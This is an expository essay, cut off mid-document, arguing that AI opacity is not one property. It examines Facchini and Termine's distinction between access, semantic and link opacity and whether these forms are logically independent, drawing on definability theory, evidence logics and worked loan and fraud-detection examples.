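# Why opacity in AI systems is not one property: access, semantic and link opacity and how they relate

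## What opacity is, and three forms of it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque to a person who lacks some knowledge or understanding that matters for their purpose, either of the system itself or of something they are using it to understand. Transparency is the absence of opacity. Writers on AI often call an opaque system a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) explains that one can see what goes into such a system and what comes out, but not why the input leads to the output. The term suggests that opacity is a single property that a system has or lacks.

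Facchini and Termine (2022) argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that "opacity" covers at least three different problems. A person may be unable to find out how the system works (access opacity), say what its contents and inferences mean (semantic opacity), or learn from it why the phenomenon it models happens (link opacity). They add that these forms are independent: none can be defined in terms of another, and none is necessary or sufficient for another. They grant that one form may still help cause another in practice.

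### A system with nothing to hide

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses an example from Tomsett and colleagues, in which a bank has a system for assessing loan risk. The system correlates data about earlier borrowers, such as income, age and home address, with whether they repaid on time. It then uses the same kinds of data about a new applicant to estimate the risk of lending to them.

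The assessor relies on machine learning, which means that a computer extracts patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Facchini and Termine distinguish three main parts in any such system. The training sample is the data set from which the system learns, here the records of earlier borrowers. The training engine is the set of procedures by which it learns. The learned model is what training produces, and it assesses new applicants.

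Suppose the bank's learned model is a small neural network. Such a network consists of simple units arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer (Müller 2025, *Deep opacity and AI*). A network with more than one hidden layer is called a deep neural network. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. With three inputs, it computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b). The weights w and the constants b are the network's parameters. A network with three inputs, one hidden layer of 100 units and a single output has 400 weights and 101 constants, or 501 parameters in total.

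Training typically starts from arbitrary parameter values. The engine runs the network on data about past borrowers, compares its estimates with what those borrowers did, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers choose the layout, the learning procedure and the data, but Zednik points out that they do not usually decide the parameters' final values.

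If the bank published the records, the training program and all 501 numbers, an engineer could recompute any applicant's estimate with a pocket calculator. But she would not find a weight that stands for careless borrowing, or a rule that turned a particular applicant down. Zednik observes that developers typically have the parameter values and are often the first to ask for further explanation. The difficulty is greater with large systems. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even a system's own creators, who have the source code, the architecture, the trained parameters and the data sets, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision.

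### Opaque to whom

The engineer, the rejected applicant and a regulator are each missing something different about this network. The best-known definition of opacity allows for this because it doesn't specify who is unable to inspect the process. It comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. In 2004 he called the relation between a simulation's initial and final states opaque because, in the passage that Doboszewski and Elder quote, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification".

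His 2009 definition, which Beisbart (2021) reproduces and criticises in *Opacity thought through*, does specify to whom a process is opaque. A process is opaque to an agent X at a moment t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, so one unknown relevant element is enough to make it opaque. On Zednik's reading, an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the system's output.

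Because the definition includes X and t, a process is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the same process may be opaque to a person today and transparent to her next month, once she has learned more about it, and that at any given time it may be more opaque to her than to her colleague. Müller accordingly treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system. For example, when a bank tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", the applicant may be unable to learn the reasons even though the bank could find them out if it wanted to.

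Although opacity is relative in this way, a system can still be opaque to every human being. Humphreys himself added a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements of a process. Doboszewski and Elder focus on opacity that comes from the sheer complexity of a computation, which they take to affect all users equally. Beisbart suggests that when philosophers call simulations opaque without saying to whom, we can take them to mean opaque to a person of average abilities.

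Beisbart's main complaint is that the definition is unclear about what it means to know an element and which elements are relevant. Knowing an element might mean knowing that it exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. As for relevance, if we treat the loan calculation as one step from data to estimate, the engineer knows all there is to know, so nothing is opaque to her. If we divide it into single multiplications, we may well doubt that each one matters to anybody. Beisbart also rejects letting the agent's own interests decide relevance, since a process would then stop being opaque to someone merely because she did not care about its elements.

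Zednik's earlier proposal to tie relevance to a person's role helps with this last difficulty. A bank teller has to know what sort of data to enter and which output to pass on. An engineer has to identify the variables that lie between input and output and be able to intervene on them. An engineer who has lost interest in the network still has to repair it, and what she doesn't know about it still hinders her. Roles will not settle every case (a curious citizen has no such role), but they keep opacity from depending on whether someone happens to be interested. People and groups with such roles are the system's stakeholders.

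Beisbart (2026) writes that one can use "opacity" as an umbrella term for the various difficulties people have with machine learning, or reserve it for one specific problem that largely explains those difficulties. Facchini and Termine use it in the first way. They call opacity a plural concept whose meaning varies with the context and with the stakeholder's purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities.

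### Opacity as a feature of the machine

Facchini and Termine oppose what they call the received view, which leaves the stakeholder out. They find it, mostly unstated, in the technical literature on explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making AI systems easier for people to understand. On this view, some systems are opaque in themselves because they are complex and sub-symbolic. A sub-symbolic system works with large sets of numbers, none of which individually stands for anything in particular, whereas a symbolic system works with statements and rules that a person can read. Deep neural networks therefore count as black boxes. A survey by Guidotti and colleagues (2018), which Facchini and Termine quote, lists decision trees (branching series of questions about the input), rules and linear models (weighted sums) as the small set of recognised interpretable models.

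Facchini and Termine give two counterexamples to the usual ranking, which treats rule-based models as more transparent than deep neural networks. In the first, they report that researchers in the computational neuroscience of human vision regard the networks as more transparent. Both kinds of model can simulate high-level processes of vision, but only the network also helps to explain how an architecture that works somewhat like the brain, without symbols, could carry those processes out. In the second, a molecular biologist wants to understand how mutations in the genome lead to a pathological trait. She would probably find a decision tree and a deep neural network equally opaque, because neither helps to explain the mechanism by which the mutations produce the trait.

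This is weak evidence about what scientists think, because Facchini and Termine support the first case with a single article, by Cichy and Kaiser, and the biologist is imaginary. But the received view, as they state it, holds that opacity is intrinsic to the system, and one good counterexample is enough to refute that claim, even if it is hypothetical.

Whether the argument is good depends on how broadly one uses the word "opaque". A defender of the received view could reply that the neuroscientist values the network for what it shows about the brain, while the engineer complains about what she cannot follow in the network, and that only the engineer is talking about opacity. Facchini and Termine would accept the difference but conclude that "opaque" already has more than one meaning in scientific use. They do not claim that tracing a computation is ever easier in a large network than in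 a small tree, and the counterexamples do not show this. They suggest that most researchers in explainable AI are computer scientists who want to understand how a system works internally and to check its reliability, and for those purposes simple symbolic models are easier to handle.

### Access opacity

Access opacity is the form that the engineer usually has in mind. It occurs when stakeholders have limited epistemic access to the elements relevant for explaining, predicting and controlling the system's behaviour. Facchini and Termine borrow the notion of a relevant element from Humphreys. For them, access to an element consists in working out where it is located and what functional role it plays in the structure and functioning of the whole. This answers Beisbart's question about what it means to know an element. Their answer to the other question, which elements are relevant, is that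 it depends on the stakeholder's purpose.

Three things may limit access: disclosure policy, the stakeholder's background knowledge and skill, and the system's complexity. Designers may hide details for commercial, competitive or privacy reasons. Complexity depends on the system's size (the number of elements and of relations among them) and its format (the types of element and how they relate). Facchini and Termine connect these causes with the three kinds of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. They treat complexity, which is central to the received view, as one cause among others, and one that limits access only because the stakeholder's abilities are limited.

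Each part of a machine-learning system may be opaque in this way. Stakeholders may lack access to the training sample because the builders withhold it, or because it is so large and varied in format that nobody can check its reliability. Some systems keep learning in an open environment, such as the web or the streets a self-driving car drives through, which makes it practically impossible to determine afterwards which data shaped them. Facchini and Termine give Google's drawing tool Quickdraw as an example. The builders may also have converted the raw data into a numerical form that the network can process but people cannot understand. This conversion is usually irreversible, so nobody can recover the original records from the numbers. This last case partly concerns meaning, although Facchini and Termine classify it under access.

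The training engine and the learned model are computational artifacts rather than collections of data, and one can describe such artifacts at several levels of abstraction. A level of abstraction is a set of variables, each modelling an entity or activity that matters for describing the artifact. Facchini and Termine adopt five levels from the philosophers Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero. The table shows these levels for the learned model in the loan example.

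| Level | What it describes | In the loan risk assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | The functions that the artifact computes, in very general terms | From income, age and address to an estimate of risk |
| Design specification | The procedures for computing those functions, usually as transitions between states | From input values to hidden-layer values to the estimate |
| Algorithm design | The rules that carry out the procedures | Multiply by the weights, add the constant, apply the fixed function |
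| Algorithm implementation | The program that expresses the rules in code | The bank's source code |
| Algorithm execution | The physical run of the program on hardware | One calculation on one server |

Different people need different rows. A molecular biologist who merely wants to predict cancer with an AI system will probably be content with the functional specification. A computer scientist who has to check whether the training procedure is reliable may need the algorithms, the programs and even the hardware. An artifact is opaque to stakeholders, on this account, when they have limited access to the levels that both suit their background knowledge and bear on their purposes. It follows that a bank could hand its source code to a rejected applicant without making the system any less opaque to him, if he cannot read code. (Kathleen Creel's division of opacity, from 2020, also goes by levels.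 Facchini and Termine present theirs as an extension of it.)

*Update Opacity* (2026) later applied the category to systems that change while in use, so that the same input gives one output in spring and another in autumn. It classes this problem as access opacity spread over time, which depends on whether the user has sufficient access to the elements that bear on the update.

### Semantic opacity

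Our engineer with her 501 numbers may not suffer much from access opacity. She knows where every parameter sits and what it does in the calculation, but she cannot say what the numbers mean. Facchini and Termine call this problem semantic opacity. They start from a distinction in information theory between the structure of information and its meaning. In machine learning, the structural side is the learned model's mathematical and physical properties, which one studies to find out how the model works. The semantic side is the interpretation of the model. They say it has no direct relevance to how the model functions, but stakeholders depend on it to interpret what the system has learned. Semantic opacity occurs when the format in which a system stores and manipulates information prevents stakeholders from giving that information a meaning.

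It takes two forms. The first, content opacity, concerns the information that the model has learned. A rule-based system stores information as strings in a formal language, such as "if income is below 20,000 and the loan is above 50,000, then the risk is high". A standard way of giving such strings meaning, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, is to map each expression to the thing, or the set of things, that it represents. The parameters of a deep neural network have no such standard interpretation. Facchini and Termine call their meaning "instrumental", since all one can say about the parameters is that they are the values that allow the network to minimise its prediction error.

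Inferential opacity concerns the steps a system takes to get from its information to a result. A rule-based system applies rules to strings, and a reader can restate each step as reasoning. A neural network performs numerical calculations on its parameters, and stakeholders may be unable to reconstruct, in terms they understand, any reasoning those calculations amount to.

Facchini and Termine describe three circumstances in which semantic opacity arises. The model may lack a clear, well-defined interpretation. It may have one that a given stakeholder cannot grasp because they lack the cognitive resources, background knowledge or skill. Or the interpretation may be clear but give the information a meaning that is inadequate for the context. They give no example of the third circumstance, but suppose the bank's rules refer to "segment C customers". The phrase has an exact meaning in the marketing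 department, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again. Because of the second and third circumstances, semantic opacity depends on the stakeholder as much as access opacity does, and a rule-based system may be semantically opaque too.

Zednik reports that many deep networks learn high-level representations, which capture abstract properties of the data but do not map neatly onto individual parameter values. A parameter with no meaning of its own may therefore belong to a larger pattern that has one. This is compatible with what Facchini and Termine say about parameters, but it qualifies the contrast between readable rules and meaningless numbers, since some of what a neural network learns may be interpretable even if its individual parameters are not.

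### Link opacity

The molecular biologist from the second counterexample may be able to follow every branch of her decision tree and say what each one means, and still not learn why the mutations make people ill. Facchini and Termine call this link opacity. It occurs when scientists use an AI system to model a target phenomenon, the part of the world they want to predict or explain, and the system conveys inadequate or insufficient information about the elements that are relevant for explaining, predicting and controlling that phenomenon. Access opacity is defined with the same three verbs, but applied to the system's behaviour instead of the world's. The name refers to the link between a model and what it represents. Facchini and Termine compare link opacity with link uncertainty, which the philosopher Emily Sullivan introduced for models that lack adequate empirical support connecting them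 to their target.

Facchini and Termine count many models that predict very well as link-opaque. A model qualifies if scientists cannot get from it what they need to explain or control the phenomenon. This matters most in fully data-driven research, where learned models replace the classical scientific ones. When researchers use AI only for statistical analysis and keep their classical models, those models can provide the explanation.

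What may be missing is information about causes, mechanisms or laws, and each has its own sub-form. Causal opacity occurs when a system cannot reconstruct the causal chains behind the phenomena it predicts. Facchini and Termine explain it with the help of a hierarchy due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions into three layers. Applied to the biologist's problem they run as follows:

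- Association: how common is the disease among people who have the mutation? In Pearl's notation this is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x.
- Intervention: how common would it be if we brought the mutation about, or repaired it? This is P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks an action instead of an observation.
- Counterfactual: would this patient, who has the mutation and is ill, have stayed healthy without it?

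Answering a question at one layer requires information from that layer or a higher one. A data set of patients is enough to answer the first question but not the other two, because a mutation may accompany a disease without causing it, for instance when both have a common cause. Those two questions require a structural causal model, which in turn requires hypotheses about what influences what, usually drawn as a diagram with arrows. Facchini and Termine write that machine-learning systems usually work at the layer of association.

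Opacity of mechanisms concerns the entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. On one account that Facchini and Termine cite, scientists find mechanisms by breaking a phenomenon down into simpler activities and identifying which parts of the system carry them out. This requires hypotheses that scientists cannot infer from observational data alone.

They are more selective about opacity of laws, and distinguish two kinds of law. Some laws only state a regularity between observable quantities, as Charles's law does for the volume and temperature of a gas. A learning system could easily extract such a law from enough measurements. Other laws relate observable quantities to an unobservable cause that scientists have postulated. Their example is Gauss's law, which connects electric charge with the electric field. Scientists value the second kind more highly because these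 laws bring many phenomena under one representation and show how one might control them. Learning systems fail to supply laws of this second kind.

Facchini and Termine attribute the failure in all three cases to a lack of imagination, saying that AI systems cannot form hypotheses that go beyond the data. They give little support for this sweeping claim about the technology of the time, but the definition does not depend on it. If a system does convey the mechanism that a biologist is looking for, it is not link-opaque to her in that respect.

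### The claim of independence

Two of the three names changed between drafts. Facchini and Termine's July 2021 draft, *Towards a Taxonomy of Pragmatic Opacity*, distinguished structural, link and informational opacity. Their December 2021 draft, *A First Contextual Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, used the terms access, link and semantic opacity, and the April 2022 version kept them. "Structural" presumably became "access" and "informational" became "semantic". Creel uses "structural" in a narrower sense, which concerns how code implements an algorithm.

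Near the end of the 2022 version, Facchini and Termine claim that the three forms are "conceptually and logically independent". They explain that "none of them is definable in terms of another" and that "none of them represents a necessary or sufficient condition for the occurrence of another". They then describe some circumstances in which the forms can influence each other. They repeat the independence claim in the conclusion, but in neither place do they argue for it or say which cases would support it.

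## What it means for forms of opacity to be independent

Facchini and Termine's claim contains several theses, and a case that proves one of them may not prove the others. Even if no form of opacity is necessary or sufficient for another, one form might still be definable in terms of another, and the forms might not be "logically independent" in the usual sense, which is a stronger condition.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

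A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A, so a single case of B without A refutes the claim. A is sufficient for B if A never occurs without B, so a single case of A without B refutes that claim. For example, access opacity is not sufficient for semantic opacity if a system can be access-opaque to a person who can still say what its contents mean. The system can be imaginary, provided that its description is coherent, because the claim is about what is possible.

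"A is necessary for B" is equivalent to "B is sufficient for A", so three forms of opacity give six separate claims to refute, each that one form never occurs without another. A system with only access opacity refutes two of them: that access opacity never occurs without semantic opacity, and that it never occurs without link opacity. Three cases, each with a different form on its own, refute all six.

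Logical independence is harder to establish because it requires all four combinations of two properties to be possible: both, neither, A alone and B alone. For example, a system can be either opaque or transparent to a given person for a given purpose, but it cannot be both or neither. Opacity and transparency are therefore not logically independent, even though neither is necessary or sufficient for the other.

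### Definability

Definability is a different matter from necessity and sufficiency. We can define "transparent" as "not opaque", even though neither property is necessary or sufficient for the other. Conversely, a thing must be coloured to be red, but "coloured" does not define "red", since a red fence and a green fence are both coloured.

The two fences are a simple example of a method that the logician Alessandro Padoa described in 1900. To show that A cannot be defined in terms of B, one describes two situations that are alike in everything about B but differ in A. Any definition of A in terms of B would give the same result in both situations, so it would be wrong about A in at least one of them.

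*Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (Van Benthem, 2026) gives the exact version. Suppose a theory T has a vocabulary L and one further predicate P. An explicit definition of P is a formula φ that uses only L, such that T implies ∀x(Px ↔ φ(x)), meaning that for every x, x is P if and only if φ is true of x. A model of T is a situation in which T is true. P is implicitly definable if any two models of T with the same objects and the same interpretation of L also agree on P. A Padoa pair is two models of T that have the same objects and the same interpretation of L but differ on P.

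An explicit definition always makes P implicitly definable. The converse is far from obvious, but Evert Willem Beth proved it for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". nLab's *Beth definability theorem* dates this proof to 1953. It follows that whenever a predicate has no explicit definition in first-order logic, some pair of models shows this by Padoa's method.

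Implicit definability is related to supervenience in philosophy. Mental states supervene on physical states, for example, if two situations that are physically alike must also be mentally alike. Van Benthem notes that this is attractive partly because it ties the mental to the physical without requiring a formula that explains the mental away. Somebody could similarly hold that the facts about a person's access to a system determine whether she can interpret it, although nobody can write down how.

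That position is coherent because Beth's theorem does not extend to every logic. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *On Definability in Multimodal Logic*, studied logics with operators such as "the agent knows that" and "the agent believes that". In one standard logic, an agent's beliefs fix what she knows, but no formula about her beliefs defines "knows". Knowledge is then implicitly but not explicitly definable from belief. Opacity is about what people know and understand, so this difference could matter for it too. Facchini and Termine do not say which kind of definability they have in mind. If they mean the wider kind, where fixing the facts about B always fixes the facts about A, then a Padoa pair rules out both kinds, because explicit definability entails implicit definability in these logics too.

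*Comprehension and Knowledge* (2020) applies the same idea to two notions close to meaning and access. It proves that knowing cannot be defined through comprehending in a formal language with an operator for each. The proof compares two models. The first has only state 1, and the second adds another state that the agent cannot tell apart from it. Every sentence has only one meaning in both models, and state 1 satisfies the same sentences in each, as long as they do not use the word "knows". What the agent knows can still differ, because in the second model she cannot rule out the other state. The theorem is about sentences, not neural networks, so it settles nothing about Facchini and Termine's forms. A similar proof for those forms would compare two people who are alike in everything that concerns the meaning of a system but differ in what they can find out about it.

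### Two at a time and three at once

Three properties may be independent in every pair and still not be independent together. Suppose that C holds when exactly one of A and B holds. The possible cases are then:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations, so any two of A, B and C are independent of each other. But A and B together determine C. Facchini and Termine write that no form is definable "in terms of another", and C meets that condition because neither A nor B defines it alone.

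The three cases that refuted the six claims about necessity and sufficiency also don't show that the three forms are independent, because they are compatible with every system having exactly one form of opacity. If that were so, one could define a link-opaque system as one that is neither access-opaque nor semantically opaque. Ruling out all such connections requires each of the 2³ = 8 combinations of the three forms to be possible.

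Mathematicians have applied this kind of test to sets of axioms, where each added axiom doubles the number of examples needed. *On the complete independence of the postulates for betweenness* (1924) examined eleven sets of axioms for one point lying between two others. A set of six axioms needed 64 examples and a set of seven needed 128. Ten of the eleven sets were completely independent.

Even eight cases would rule out only truth-functional definitions, which determine whether one form is present solely from whether each of the others is. For example, a person may be tall, have a tall neighbour, both or neither, so the two properties are logically independent. Yet "has a tall neighbour" can be defined using "tall" and "neighbour". This is possible because the definition refers to other people as well as the person in question.

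A definition of semantic opacity could work in the same way. It might say that a description of a system is semantically opaque to a user whenever she lacks access to the next description down, such as the program beneath the algorithm. Finding every combination of access and semantic opacity at a single level of abstraction would not refute this definition. A Padoa pair would refute it. This is a pair of situations in which users have the same access to every part of the system at every level, but only one user can say what its contents mean.

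### What a test case must hold fixed

Opacity is relative to a person and her purpose, so it is easy to produce a counterexample that isn't one. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers apply "opacity" sometimes to the computational elements of an AI model and sometimes to the model itself, and that they may mean either a property of the system or the situation of the people who deal with it. If we judge one form of opacity of one thing and another form of something else, we have not found a combination of the two forms. Five conditions have to stay the same within a case, and the bank's loan assessor shows what goes wrong if one of them shifts:

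- Stakeholder: the engineer can locate all 501 parameters, while the rejected applicant cannot say what any of them means. This gives us two people with different problems, and does not show that one person could have semantic opacity without access opacity.
- Purpose: the engineer may know enough to recompute an estimate but too little to repair the network. Her access is sufficient for one purpose and insufficient for the other.
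- Time: she may be unable to trace the calculation in March and able to interpret its result in April, after a course on neural networks. By then she may also be able to trace the calculation.
- System part: the bank may withhold the training sample and publish a learned model that consists of readable rules. The sample is then access-opaque and the model's contents are clear, but these are verdicts on different parts.
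- Level of abstraction: somebody may be able to read the source code and have no idea what the values in the hidden layer stand for. The code and the hidden-layer values belong to different descriptions of the model.

When link opacity is at issue, the purpose has to include understanding the target phenomenon. A biologist who uses a model to study a disease may want to know how the model works in order to understand the disease, and both forms of opacity are then relevant to a single purpose. If we switch to an engineer who only wants to fix the software, we change the purpose and probably the stakeholder too.

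These conditions apply within a case. They may change between cases because a claim such as "access opacity is never present without semantic opacity" covers every person, purpose and system, so a single exception refutes it.

### A logic of input, procedure and output

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, give a formal example of three independent forms of opacity, which differ from Facchini and Termine's. They start from Humphreys's 2009 definition but object that it leaves knowledge undefined. To fix this, they follow Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019), which treats the steps of a computation as steps in a justification, and opacity as a failure to justify some of them.

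Kubyshkina and Petrolo define an algorithm as opaque to an agent at a given time if and only if she then lacks an epistemic justification for at least one of its input, procedure and output. Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. The user may not know which images the developers trained it on (input opacity). She may not know what the hidden layers do (procedure opacity). Or the network may classify two faces as belonging to different people when she knows they belong to the same person (output opacity). Output opacity fits oddly with the other two, because the algorithm still counts as opaque to a user who understands exactly why the network made a mistake and rightly rejects its answer.

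They express the definition in logic with one operator for each component. Kφ means the agent knows the input data φ, □φ means she has evidence for the procedure φ, and Bφ means she believes the output φ. The algorithm is opaque to her if at least one of the three is false: ¬Kφ₁ ∨ ¬□φ₂ ∨ ¬Bφ₃.

The operators get their meaning from a set of worlds, which are the ways things might be for all the agent knows. Each piece of evidence is the set of worlds it leaves open, and the set of all worlds always counts as a piece of evidence. Kφ is true if φ holds in every world. □φ is true if φ holds throughout at least one piece of evidence. For belief, the agent combines her evidence into the largest collections whose members do not conflict, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo call scenarios. Bφ is true if φ holds in every world that at least one scenario leaves open.

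Their models have four worlds, w, v₁, v₂ and v₃. In the transparent model, the only evidence is the set of all four. In the three opaque models, the agent has a second piece of evidence, which rules out v₃. The two pieces do not conflict, so her beliefs depend on w, v₁ and v₂, the worlds that both leave open.

| Model | Where the input holds | Where the procedure holds | Where the output holds |
|---|---|---|---|
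| Transparent | everywhere | everywhere | everywhere |
| Input opacity alone | w, v₁, v₃ | w, v₁, v₂ | everywhere |
| Procedure opacity alone | everywhere | v₁ | everywhere |
| Output opacity alone | everywhere | w, v₁, v₂ | w, v₁, v₃ |

In the model of input opacity, the input does not hold at v₂, so the agent does not know it. The procedure holds throughout her second piece of evidence and the output holds everywhere, so she has the other two justifications. In the model of procedure opacity, the procedure holds only at v₁, and neither piece of evidence narrows the possibilities to v₁ alone. In the model of output opacity, the output does not hold at v₂, which both pieces of evidence leave open, so she does not believe it.

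Kubyshkina and Petrolo show that none of their forms of opacity is necessary or sufficient for another, using three countermodels that each lack exactly one justification. They do not give models in which two or three justifications are missing, but these are easy to construct by keeping the two pieces of evidence and letting each of the three items hold either everywhere or only at v₁. An item has its justification if it holds everywhere and lacks it if it holds only at v₁, so these choices give all eight combinations of present and missing justifications.

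### Why the forms come out independent

The construction is easy because Kubyshkina and Petrolo give each operator its own domain. K applies only to inputs, □ only to procedures and B only to outputs, and nothing in the logic connects an input with a procedure. They assume independence before they introduce the logic, calling the three components "at least in principle, independent" when they state the definition. The models therefore show that this assumption is consistent, but not that it is true of algorithms.

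If K and □ shared a domain, so that both applied to the same item φ, the two forms of opacity would not be independent. If the agent knows φ, then φ holds in every world. The set of all worlds is one of her pieces of evidence, so φ holds throughout a piece of evidence, and □φ is true. Knowing φ would therefore entail having evidence for φ, and an agent without evidence for φ would also not know φ. By similar reasoning, knowing φ would entail believing φ. In *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2013) include both entailments among the axioms of their evidence logic, which belongs to the same family as the logic that Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapted.

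The entailments would still not make belief definable. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that no formula in terms of knowledge, evidence and plausibility defines belief, even though knowledge entails it. Their proof uses an agent with an endless series of evidence about a number: it is at least 0, at least 1, and so on. Any finite selection from this evidence is consistent, but no number satisfies all of it. The agent's one scenario leaves no world open, so in this logic she believes everything, including contradictions. An agent in a model with a single world believes no contradictions, but every formula that leaves out belief has the same truth value in both models. The argument is closely related to Padoa's method, and gives a formal counterpart to "red" and "coloured", where the first entails the second but does not define it.

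Kubyshkina and Petrolo have a reason to give input, procedure and output separate domains, since a photograph, a calculation and a verdict are different sorts of thing. But in real systems the three are connected. In *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (2023), Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero acknowledge that the earlier logic was too idealised and left these relations implicit, and they now describe the components as "related, but irreducible".

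The follow-up is about classifiers, systems that sort data points under labels, and uses first-order evidence logic with a single domain of data points. In one example, a user gives a photograph of a cat to a system that identifies dogs by the shape of the head, the shape of the nose and the length of the whiskers. The cat's head meets the system's criterion for a dog, but its nose and whiskers do not. The user has a justification for the input if she does not rule out that the photograph meets the head criterion and fails the other two. She has a justification for the procedure if, for every possible input, she has evidence of a process that leads from the input to the result. She has a justification for the output if she does not disbelieve the result for the photograph. The conditions for input and output are weaker than the earlier ones, which required her to know the input and believe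 the output.

Procedure and output opacity are also less independent than before. Their conditions now refer to the same process, and van Benthem and colleagues prove that in every finite model of evidence-based belief, an agent who has evidence for a statement does not disbelieve it. A user who has evidence of the process for every input has it for the cat, so in a finite model she cannot disbelieve the result. Procedure justification is then sufficient for output justification, which means that output opacity cannot occur without procedure opacity. In Petrolo and colleagues' two-world example of a missing output justification, the process does not work for the cat in either world, so the user lacks evidence for it and the procedure justification is missing too. Output opacity can occur without procedure opacity only in an infinite model, such as the one with the endless series of numbers.

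Petrolo and colleagues still say the three conditions can in theory occur independently, but their more realistic definitions support this less well than the earlier ones did. The same difficulty could arise for Facchini and Termine, because access and semantic opacity may both concern one learned model, and link opacity concerns what that model conveys about the world. Whether these forms are independent therefore depends on whether their definitions allow each combination, and can't be settled by stipulating that they are about separate things.

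### Logical, causal and statistical independence

Logical independence is about which combinations of opacity are possible. One form of opacity may still cause another, since a cause need not be sufficient for its effect on its own. Facchini and Termine also say that limited access to a learned model may contribute to link opacity. This is a causal claim, so it is compatible with their claim of independence.

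Statistical independence instead concerns how often properties occur together in a population. Suppose that of 100 systems, 45 have both access and semantic opacity for their users, 45 have neither, 5 have only access opacity and 5 have only semantic opacity. All four combinations occur, so the two forms are logically independent. But they are not statistically independent, because 90 per cent of the access-opaque systems are also semantically opaque, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Kubyshkina and Petrolo may well be describing a pattern of this kind when they remark that the forms they distinguish are "entangled" in most real algorithms. Such a pattern doesn't establish that either form causes the other, since a system's size might make it both hard to trace and hard to interpret.

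A lack of correlation would not establish logical independence either. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, A could be heads on the first coin, B heads on the second, and C heads on exactly one of them. Any two of these properties are statistically independent, because each of their four possible combinations has a probability of one quarter. But A and B together determine C, so a survey that found no correlation between any two forms of opacity could still miss a connection among all three.

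## Access opacity and semantic opacity compared

Access opacity and semantic opacity are easy to confuse because both may concern the inside of the same learned model. To separate them, we need one model that someone can trace but not interpret, and another that someone can interpret but not trace.

### A model that anyone can compute

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a company may use a certain model. It takes three numbers, V1, V2 and V3, and computes the score

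s = 2V1 − 3V2 + V3.

The verdict is "yes" if s is above 4 and "no" otherwise. For V1 = 1, V2 = −1 and V3 = 0.5, the score is 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the verdict is "yes". If V2 rises to 0, the score falls to 2.5 and the verdict changes to "no". The auditor knows where each weight is and what it does, so she can predict the verdict for any input and work out how to change it. For Facchini and Termine, having access to an element means knowing its location and its functional role, so the model is not access-opaque to her. But she cannot tell whether it is about card payments, tumours or rainfall.

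The auditor's model is simulatable but not decomposable, as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines these two notions of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that this second requirement rules out some models with anonymous features (input variables). Feature names would help the auditor, but they might not tell her everything about a weight. As Lipton points out, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features also include old age or a weak immune system.

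A second auditor has the same model and the same coded data, but a former employee has told him that V1 is the number of purchases in the last hour, V2 the age of the account and V3 the distance from the cardholder's home. Neither auditor has seen an original record. They know the same things about where everything in the system is and what it does, because the names play no part in the calculation. Renaming V2 "rainfall" would not change any score. But only the second auditor can say what the model means. The two auditors have the same access but differ in semantic opacity. They are therefore a Padoa pair, and no definition of semantic opacity in terms of access to the system can be right about both.

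Secrecy can cause either access opacity or semantic opacity, depending on what people keep secret. Facchini and Termine list it among the causes of access opacity, and if the company had hidden the weights, the first auditor could not trace the model. But the company hid the names, which she does not need for tracing it, so her problem is semantic opacity even though someone has kept information from her.

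Outsiders can read the values in *creditcard*, a popular data set on card fraud that Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) released, but they are not told what most of its columns mean. The data set covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. For confidentiality, the public version keeps only the time and amount of each payment unchanged and replaces the other features with 28 columns named V1 to V28. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) describes this as withholding the features' labels and semantics.

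The missing names are only part of the difficulty. The 28 columns are principal components, which are weighted sums of the original features. The first is the weighted sum that varies most from one payment to the next, and each later one varies most among those that do not correlate with any earlier component. One column might combine how much a person usually spends, how many shops she uses and how long ago she last paid. Even a reader who had the original names might find no ordinary word for such a mixture.

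In *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026) trained what they call a "glass-box" model on these data. The model adds up separate contributions from individual features and pairs of features, and users can inspect each one. Its ROC-AUC was 0.983, which means that it rates a randomly chosen fraudulent payment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one about 98 per cent of the time. Fazel and colleagues write that the model can highlight the key factors behind fraud detection and so help card issuers refine their strategies. But one of the features they single out for its association with fraud is V17, and outsiders don't know what V17 represents. Whoever supplied the data could presumably decode it. The same method would also yield named factors if applied to named features, but the model would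 be no easier to inspect than this one.

### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

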